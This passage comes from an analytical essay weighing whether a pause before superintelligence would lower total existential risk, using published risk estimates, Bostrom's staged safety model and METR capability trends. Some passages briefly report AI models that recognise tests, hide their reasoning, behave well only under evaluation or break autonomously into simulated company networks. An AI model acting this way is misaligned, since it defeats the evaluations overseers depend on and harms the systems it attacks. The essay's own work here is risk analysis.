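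Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that it leaves out how the benefits are distributed. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally bad. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, however fair the lottery. These are good reasons to reject the atrocity, but they are also reasons to think that expected years of life are not all that matters morally, and they do little to make the gamble attractive.

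Another commenter imagined earlier generations following the same reasoning. Each would have had reason to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of escaping death, and if they had kept taking that risk, we probably wouldn't be here.

Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which rival moral theories share power. He doesn't claim that the view is correct, but he thinks it is worth knowing what that caucus would want. Its members would strongly oppose a thirty-year wait, while members who hold the impersonal view would strongly oppose a launch at 19 per cent risk. The two groups might compromise on a pause of several years with far more spending on medicine.

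### Whether AI successors would count

*Astronomical Waste* is the usual basis for the claim that even a small cut in AI risk justifies a long delay, but one critic in the effective altruism movement argues that it doesn't support that claim. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would end everything of value on Earth, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation among the stars. Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so if those systems were conscious, or had preferences that mattered, most of the future's value might survive. On this argument, treating the loss of humanity as the loss of nearly everything relies on an attachment to the human species, which isn't a utilitarian reason.

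The critic accepts that there could be a utilitarian case for delay, since AI systems might feel nothing, suffer, or fill the universe with things of no value. But supporters of delay rarely offer evidence for any of these possibilities, and one could as easily guess that AI systems would be better utilitarians than people are.

Those who replied thought the burden of proof was on anyone claiming that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, because that is a bold claim and nobody yet knows what would make a machine's preferences matter morally. They also said that future humans will share our genes and much of our culture, so their values will probably be closer to ours than an AI system's would be. The critic answered that every generation dies and gives way to one with somewhat different values, and that developers train AI systems on human writing.

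Given these replies, the value of an AI civilisation is very uncertain, but that uncertainty is enough to revive much of the case for delay. If there is an even chance that AI successors would have no moral value, a takeover destroys half the expected value of the future, and reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of five million years. To dismiss the astronomical stakes, the critic would need to be almost certain that the successors' lives would be as good as ours.

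Someone that certain would have only the interests of people now alive to consider. Suppose, as in the critic's example, that the risk is 2 per cent and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would cut each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but about 8 per cent of the world's population would die during those ten years, many of whom superintelligence might have saved. To be worthwhile for the living, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, a cut of about 0.4 points a year would be enough, since half of those who died waiting would have died at the launch anyway. McAleese guessed that the risk would fall by one point a year from a starting level of 50 per cent. If he is right, waiting is worthwhile at first even for people who care only about the living.

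## How large the other dangers are, and what advanced AI would do to them

Most of the examples so far have used an invented background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates imply almost the same figure, while a 2022 forecasting tournament produced figures between two and eleven times lower. The total-risk objection also requires that superintelligence would reduce these dangers, since otherwise they give no reason to hurry towards it. The evidence from 2026 on this is mixed.

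### The published estimates

Ord's figures come from *The Precipice* and are his own judgements, based on research on each danger. They cover the hundred years from 2020 and include permanent collapse or tyranny as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are meant to "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

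In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Hadshar explains that because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded accuracy. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so the extinction forecasts don't cover a permanent tyranny that most people survive.

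| Danger | Ord, next 100 years | Superforecasters, to 2100 | Experts, to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | No estimate |
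| Unforeseen human causes | 3.3% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Other human causes | 2% | No estimate | No estimate |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Total | About 17% | 1% | 6% |

If a danger is the same every year, we can turn its total chance *R* over *n* years into a yearly rate *h*:

h = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

For Ord's figures *n* is 100, and for the tournament's it is about 78.

| Yearly rate | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts |
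|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 0.0001% | 0.013% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.0001% | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |
| Everything except AI | 0.09% | 0.008% | 0.04% |

The bottom row combines all of Ord's separate figures except the one for AI. For the tournament, it is what remains of the total after taking out AI. AI has no row because most of its danger would come at the transition to superintelligence, rather than at a steady rate. A steady rate doesn't fit engineered pandemics very well either, since they become easier to cause as biotechnology spreads.

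During a ten-year pause, the other dangers would add about 0.9 percentage points of risk by Ord's figures, 0.4 by the experts' and 0.08 by the superforecasters'. Comparing Ord's background risk with the superforecasters' AI risk would be a mistake without a good reason, because people in the tournament who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about the others. If we use each source's own figure for AI, the pause would have to remove about 9 per cent of the AI risk to break even on Ord's estimates, 13 per cent on the experts' and 21 per cent on the superforecasters'. The three sources' figures therefore differ much less on whether a pause is worthwhile than on how dangerous the world is.

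### How little evidence lies behind them

Only the figures for natural causes are based on a long record. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, eruptions and diseases. If natural causes had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million. Ord uses this record to put the natural risk below 1 in 2,000 a century, according to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

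That reasoning does not help with dangers that people created recently. Ord knew of no scientific account of how a nuclear war with present arsenals would kill everyone, so his 1 in 1,000 is largely an allowance for something scientists may have missed. Epidemics at least have a record of smaller disasters. Tournament teams most often estimated that a disease kills more than 1 per cent of humanity about once every 300 years, which would imply a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. Most then lowered the figure for natural diseases because medicine has improved. But no past epidemic shows how much less likely a disease is to kill nearly everyone than to kill 1 per cent.

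The estimates for engineered pandemics are especially weak. The organisers feared that discussing how such a pandemic might end humanity would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Other published figures for pandemics range from about 2 per cent, in a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, to 0.01 per cent, in a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong.

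The sources disagree about whether an engineered pandemic or nuclear war is the bigger danger. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's prospects, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. This matters for AI policy because AI may affect the two dangers quite differently. The superforecasters' estimates for the separate dangers also add up to less than half a per cent, although they put the total at 1 per cent. They may have been allowing for dangers that nobody asked about, or they may have found it hard to think consistently about such small numbers.

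Small numbers confused the public. In a separate survey, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds (such as 1 in 10,000) than when asked for percentages, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested how much less. The experts were also an unusual group, because about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk.

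By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. That is a reason to distrust the 2022 estimates of AI risk, particularly the low ones. But people who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-range dangers than people who did badly, so we can't use the results to decide whose estimates for war or pandemics to believe.

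### What has changed since

Ord revisited his estimates in February 2024 and said that none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had considered. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which made extreme warming less likely.

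He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to lapse in February 2026 with no further renewal possible. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it. He thought the news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two years, but Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

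For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely a catastrophe is by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which is far less than extinction. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent.

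These answers allow a rough test of whether AI would reduce the other dangers. With rapid progress, other causes account for about 5 percentage points of the 15 per cent total risk. With slow progress, the experts attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2 per cent suggests a total of about 7 per cent, which again leaves 5 points for other causes. If the experts had expected very capable AI to prevent wars and pandemics, they should have given a lower risk from other causes with rapid progress. They seem to expect AI to add a new danger and leave the others about as large as before. The test is crude because it subtracts one median from another, and because some experts thought AI would have a part in almost any catastrophe.

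The rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence, so a critic of a pause could still expect superintelligence to give more protection against the other dangers. But no survey offers much support for that expectation, so it has to rest on arguments about what a superintelligent system could do.

### Where advanced AI could help

Advanced AI shows the most promise against disease. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord was writing *The Precipice*, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 24 November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according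 to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. Many drugs work by binding to a particular target, so designing candidates quickly could shorten the search for a treatment during an outbreak. Doctors would still have to test the treatment on patients, and factories would have to make enough of it.

AI can also look for signs of an outbreak. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample from a patient or waste water and compares it with that of known organisms. Ord points out that it could reveal a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms, because the amount of an unfamiliar sequence would keep growing. A superintelligence might do this better, but the obstacle today is that few places collect and sequence samples.

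Computer security defenders already use AI on a large scale. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI for most of the increase. Once defenders find a flaw, attackers can no longer use it by surprise, so finding more flaws first could make power grids, hospitals and banks much harder to attack in the long run.

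Finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody fixes it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Others are further behind. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that share hasn't risen, but if it stays the same while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited will double too.

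It is harder to say what AI would do for peace. An AI system could search satellite images and trade records for a hidden weapons programme, which might let governments sign treaties they now consider too easy to cheat on. It could also suggest terms acceptable to two governments that distrust each other. These hopes are reasonable, but the case for them is still mostly theoretical. Better verification helps only governments that want a treaty, and Ord's account of the end of New START mainly describes two countries on terrible terms.

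Superintelligence could presumably deflect an asteroid too, but as McAleese found, the natural dangers are small enough for that protection to wait.

### Where it could make things worse

Few people have both the skill and the desire to cause an engineered pandemic, but AI could increase the number who have the skill. Suppose each capable person has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. With 10,000 capable people, the chance that somebody tries is 1 per cent a year. With a million, it is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and an attempt might fail, but the example shows why Ord worries about access to knowledge even if human nature stays the same.

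The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest survey on the subject. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

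*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result with a simple model, supported by historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that certain kinds of AI help might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That would be a terrible disaster, but humanity survived Covid, which killed many times more people. These studies are therefore good evidence that AI raises the risk of serious epidemics, but much weaker evidence that it raises the risk of extinction.

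There are also reasons to think the estimates are too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that experts disagree about how much of the laboratory work a novice could learn from a chatbot, since some of it takes manual skill that comes with practice. Many tournament forecasters also doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they couldn't aim.

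Evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

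The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A company could pay a similar sum to attack its own network and then repair the weaknesses. But the backlog of repairs suggests that attackers would often have months to use a weakness after defenders learned of it.

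A cyberattack is unlikely to end humanity directly, but it fits Ord's idea of a risk factor, because it could disable the systems that people need in a pandemic or set off a war. Most of the 2026 panel's forecasts concern damage on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, most likely through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The panel also expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion if AI advanced rapidly and $46 billion if it advanced slowly.

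Nuclear peace depends partly on each side's belief that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. If AI made hidden submarines and mobile launchers easy to find, a government might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to use them first. Faster weapons and decisions would also leave leaders less time to discover that a warning was false. Governments have been willing to automate such decisions before, as when the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a counterstrike if its leaders were dead. But an AI system that handled warnings more accurately than people would make accidents less likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

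AI may also make lasting tyranny more likely. Two of the world's ten largest economies are now authoritarian. The 2026 panel gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least four would be by 2040, because AI improves surveillance and censorship tools.

### Nielsen's argument about dangerous knowledge

Most people who expect superintelligence to remove the other dangers assume only that it will be aligned. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that alignment isn't enough. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether science will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist.

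Nielsen's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A deeper understanding of nature gives people more power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped to produce nuclear weapons.
2. Some of the knowledge that nobody has yet discovered may be a recipe for ruin.
3. Superintelligence would speed up discovery and reduce the skill and money that people need to use it.
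4. An aligned system does what its users want, and some users want to do harm.
5. So superintelligence could bring a catastrophe closer even if no AI system ever disobeyed anybody.

Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because armies and others will want systems without such limits. Developers can also agree fairly easily on what it means to understand nature, while people will always argue about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that someone could spend a few hundred dollars to make an openly released model far more helpful to a person seeking a pandemic agent. He also concludes that alignment research brings the dangerous knowledge sooner, because making AI more controllable makes it more profitable.

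Nielsen's weakest premise is that undiscovered recipes for ruin exist. He admits that he can't prove it, and offers an example of how poor people's intuitions can be. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail didn't take a superintelligence to find. That is true, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because someone who thinks no such recipes exist can't easily be shown to be wrong until it is too late.

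One reader replied that people often foresee dangers. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists have publicly abandoned work towards "mirror" bacteria, which might evade the immune defences of most living things. A superintelligence should be even better at foreseeing harm, so developers could align it to avoid any technology that human institutions can't yet handle. Another reader argued that only an aligned superintelligence could provide stable protection, because human defences only delay the danger.

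Both replies work best if one cautious system has a decisive lead. Nielsen considers a world with many systems and many owners, where a single careless one is enough to cause a catastrophe. A dominant system could enforce caution, but whoever controlled it would have close to total power over the world, which is another danger on Ord's list.

Nielsen's argument has a fairly large effect on the case for a pause. If superintelligence would raise the background risk, postponing it gives up no protection, and going ahead would be unsafe even with alignment. But his argument doesn't support a pause on its own. Scientists may still find the same recipes without superintelligence, only more slowly, so he wants people to use the time to build defences and change what institutions reward.

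### A dangerous stretch before superintelligence

In warning against a long pause just short of superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that existential risk from other sources rises as AI becomes more capable and falls once an aligned superintelligence exists. Suppose this other risk is 0.1 per cent a year before advanced AI, 0.5 per cent a year with systems just short of superintelligence, and almost zero afterwards. A ten-year pause before the rise would add about 1 per cent of other risk. The same pause just short of superintelligence would add about 5 per cent, so it would be worthwhile only if it made superintelligence considerably safer. By late 2026 some of the rise has probably happened, given what AI can do in virology and in attacking computer networks.

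The 2026 panel's forecasts fit only part of this picture. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. That works out at about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year for the rest of the century. The experts do seem to expect the danger to fall, but only by half, and only after decades of living with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans. A short dangerous stretch with safety on the other side would look quite different. (The forecasts are round numbers, so we shouldn't read much into their exact shape.)

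The danger could also fall during a pause. In the biosecurity survey, experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original 0.3, if AI companies also prevented people from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures don't require superintelligence, and if governments took them early in a pause, most of the added danger of this kind from present systems might disappear.

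On the other hand, the danger could keep growing during a pause that only stopped companies from training stronger models. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones. If only the leading developers stopped, the downloadable models would catch up, and everyone would have access to abilities that a few companies now guard, without the safeguards those companies can impose. This is another reason for a late pause to cover existing models as well as new ones.

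### Whether narrow AI could do the job

If narrow AI could provide the same protection, a pause on superintelligence would sacrifice much less. Ralston argues that advanced AI will save lives but needn't be general to do it. He wants developers to put their resources into specialised systems, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, and to spread the benefits of the AI that already exists.

Vaccines provide some support for this. Researchers at MIT built VaxSeer, a system to help choose the strains for each year's flu vaccine. CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* reports that VaxSeer's choices matched the strains in circulation better than the World Health Organization's recommendations did. VaxSeer can't plan an attack or copy itself to another computer. Its lead developer, Wenxian Shi, credits its accuracy to 20 years of data from 166 institutions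 in 136 countries. A more intelligent system without those data would probably have done worse.

Organisations are building more tools of this sort. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes two planned global platforms that would use AI for infectious disease research and outbreak response. Thomsen runs the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Hatchett runs CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Some of the most useful defences hardly involve AI. Ord recommends better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. These would work against pathogens nobody has identified yet, and they are of no use to an attacker.

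OpenAI's protein results support Ralston's case less than AlphaFold does, because they show a general model doing much of the work that specialised models used to do. It designs proteins by reasoning and writing code. But specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and GPT-6.2 isn't a superintelligence. Most proposals for a pause would let people keep using existing general models, at least below some limit, so the fair comparison is between superintelligence and everything people could do with the AI they already have.

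Narrow tools also carry risks. A model that designs useful proteins could help someone design harmful ones, and a specialised model may be unable to detect what its user intends. Governments would need to control access to the riskiest tools. These risks are a reason to be careful with narrow AI, but they lend little support to building superintelligence, which would have the same abilities and many more.

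Experts expect much larger health gains from rapid AI progress than from slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in June and July 2026 for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The median expert also expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

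So narrow AI and ordinary research might deliver some of the benefit, but probably not all of it. Even in the rapid scenario, the expected gain is about a decade of life, far less than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments were the main thing people with these diseases lacked. They blamed poverty and weak health systems, which a better AI model can't fix by itself.

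Narrow AI is least useful against unforeseen dangers, because nobody can build a specialised tool against a threat they haven't thought of. Such tools could plausibly reduce the risk from engineered pandemics, which make up a little over a third of Ord's background risk, but about 60 per cent comes from unforeseen and other human causes. A general superintelligence might recognise an unforeseen threat and invent a defence in time, which is the best reason to think that narrow AI can't fully replace it. But Nielsen expects superintelligence to uncover unforeseen dangers as well, and an attacker might need only one of them.

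## Whether a pause would make AI safer

If the other dangers are as small as most published estimates suggest, a pause doesn't have to make AI much safer to lower total existential risk. By Ord's figures, they are about 0.09 per cent a year. If launching superintelligence now carried a 20 per cent risk, Binder's rule would favour waiting another year as long as that cut the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Supporters of a pause expect a far larger cut. Critics think it might be close to zero, or that a pause would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much a year's wait would cut the risk, and the evidence is indirect.

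### How much a year is worth

AI may be improving faster than people can learn to manage it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

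At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. After a one-year pause, the best models would still be handling tasks of about 27 hours, rather than the 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) they would have reached without it.

AI is advancing faster than people can study and regulate it. By the time researchers finish a six-month study of a new model, the best models can do tasks three times as long. If a law takes two years to pass, the systems it applies to would be able to do tasks a hundred times as long as when it was drafted. During a pause, researchers and lawmakers could catch up.

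Testing is falling behind too. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, which becomes very expensive for long tasks. Having three people each attempt 50 tasks of 270 hours would take more than 20 years of working time in total. Outsiders also struggle to report what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. MIT Technology Review thinks people often misread even METR's published time-horizon chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

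The doubling time of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would mean that time horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

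It is less clear how well the trend on these tasks applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a year's pause would hold back less capability than METR's trend suggests. But breaking into a computer network has a checkable result, so METR's faster trend may be the better guide to that danger.

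### What researchers could learn without newer models

Whether a pause would make AI safer depends partly on how much safety researchers would achieve during it. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that they would achieve little, because alignment research needs current frontier systems. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this work accomplished very little and spread some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring on another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become entrenched because nobody could test them.

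She contrasted those years with what came after. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This method turned erratic language models into helpful assistants, and researchers could refine it only because they had good language models to train.

Her critics replied that such training may teach a model to play a pleasant character without changing what it would do if it had power. They also thought she drew too much from the failure of the older theories. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, early attempts were likely to fail, and their failure doesn't show that the newer methods will work.

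Belrose's argument has held up fairly well against the pause proposed in 2023. In six months with GPT-4, researchers would have learned little about systems that recognise tests, hide their reasoning or break into other companies' computers. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense then. The argument is weaker against a pause that starts now, because researchers would still have the models of late 2026, which do all of these things and which nobody yet understands well. Researchers could probably learn from these models for years, though some of the lessons might not apply to a superintelligence.

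The effect of a pause on safety would also depend on what companies did with the rest of their research budgets. Suppose a company uses 10 per cent of its research computing power for safety. If it moved half of the remainder to safety during a pause, the share would rise to 55 per cent. Safety research would probably speed up, though it wouldn't go 5.5 times as fast, because good ideas and experienced people are scarce. But a company that couldn't sell new models might cut its research budget instead.

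A strict ban could also prohibit some safety work. Training with human feedback made models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful. A government that banned research towards more capable general AI, as the MIRI draft treaty would, might have to decide whether to allow the next method that does both.

### Bostrom's staged model

In his simpler models, Bostrom assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. In a more elaborate one, the rate depends on whether the dangerous system exists yet. Until it does, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year. Once the system exists but before its developer deploys it widely, they can study the system itself, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier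 problems.

The table applies one of his schedules to a system that starts with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Stage, once the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | 6.6% after ten more years |

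Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people now alive, finds that the best pause in one scenario is 16 months. Those months remove nearly half the risk, while the next five years remove only another 2.4 percentage points. The best pause would be less than four months if the starting risk were 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it were 80 per cent or more. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a powerful system and then pause before full deployment.

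Even someone who cares only about total existential risk, and not specifically about people now alive, could favour a pause just before deployment. If they put the background risk at 0.1 per cent a year, they would want to wait about 33 years on this schedule. Most of the benefit would come early. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 80 per cent to 89.4 per cent after 16 months and to 91.3 per cent after 6.3 years. Waiting the other 27 years would add less than one percentage point.

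The case for hurrying beforehand depends much more on whose lives count. In another of Bostrom's examples, the powerful system is five years away, and the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year until the system arrives. If developers could choose the arrival date, he finds it best to build the system immediately, pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of 10.5 per cent. If they let it arrive on schedule, they would pause for under four months and launch at 8.2 per cent. Hurrying brings the launch forward by four years, during which many people would otherwise die of age and disease, but it adds 2.2 points of AI risk. It avoids only 0.4 points of background risk, so in this example it raises total existential risk.

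Bostrom chose the rates and the lengths of the stages as illustrations, and his best pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years are the points where one stage ends and the next begins. If the fast progress lasted three years, a longer pause would be best. The windfall is plausible, but it could be small if the system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the experiments would be dangerous if the developers couldn't contain the system.

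### Whether anyone could hold a pause that late

Stopping may be hardest at the last moment, when it matters most. By then a company would have a system worth an enormous amount of money, and perhaps a decisive military advantage, and it would know that rivals were close to building a similar system.

The leading company could pause on its own until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself, but he puts the current lead at only a few months. In the example above, a leader three months ahead could cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent before losing its lead. If the competitor then launched its own system with a 20 per cent risk, the leader's pause would have achieved nothing.

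AI may also be shrinking these leads. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and much of the evidence can be interpreted in several ways. If a rival also doubled its speed, it could make the progress that once took six months in three.

A joint pause could last longer. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. They would have to prepare soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published after METR's estimate, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone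 than on the best human researchers without AI. Even the most bullish forecaster had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029, so the forecast has changed a lot in a few months and could change back. If it is right, governments have about a year to agree on inspections and arrange them.

An earlier pause would be easier to maintain, since nobody would have to give up a finished system. But Bostrom worries that if people stop too early and see no benefit, they will be less willing to stop again when it would help more. To reduce that problem, governments could now build the means to pause and decide later when to use them, as Barnett and Scher propose with their Off Switch.

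### How progress could jump when a pause ends

A long pause on training could also leave a compute overhang, which would build up as follows:

1. Developers stop training stronger models, but factories keep making chips, and companies buy them to run the models they already have.
2. Researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, so a training run of a given size would produce a better model each year.
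3. The gap widens between the models that exist and the models that developers could train.
4. When the pause ends, developers close the gap in one step.

Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective computing power would then grow 12-fold a year. The table shows the growth that would accumulate during a three-year pause.

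| What continues during the pause | Effective computing power at the end |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 1,728 times as much |
| Chips only | 64 times |
| Algorithms only | 27 times |
| Neither | No change |

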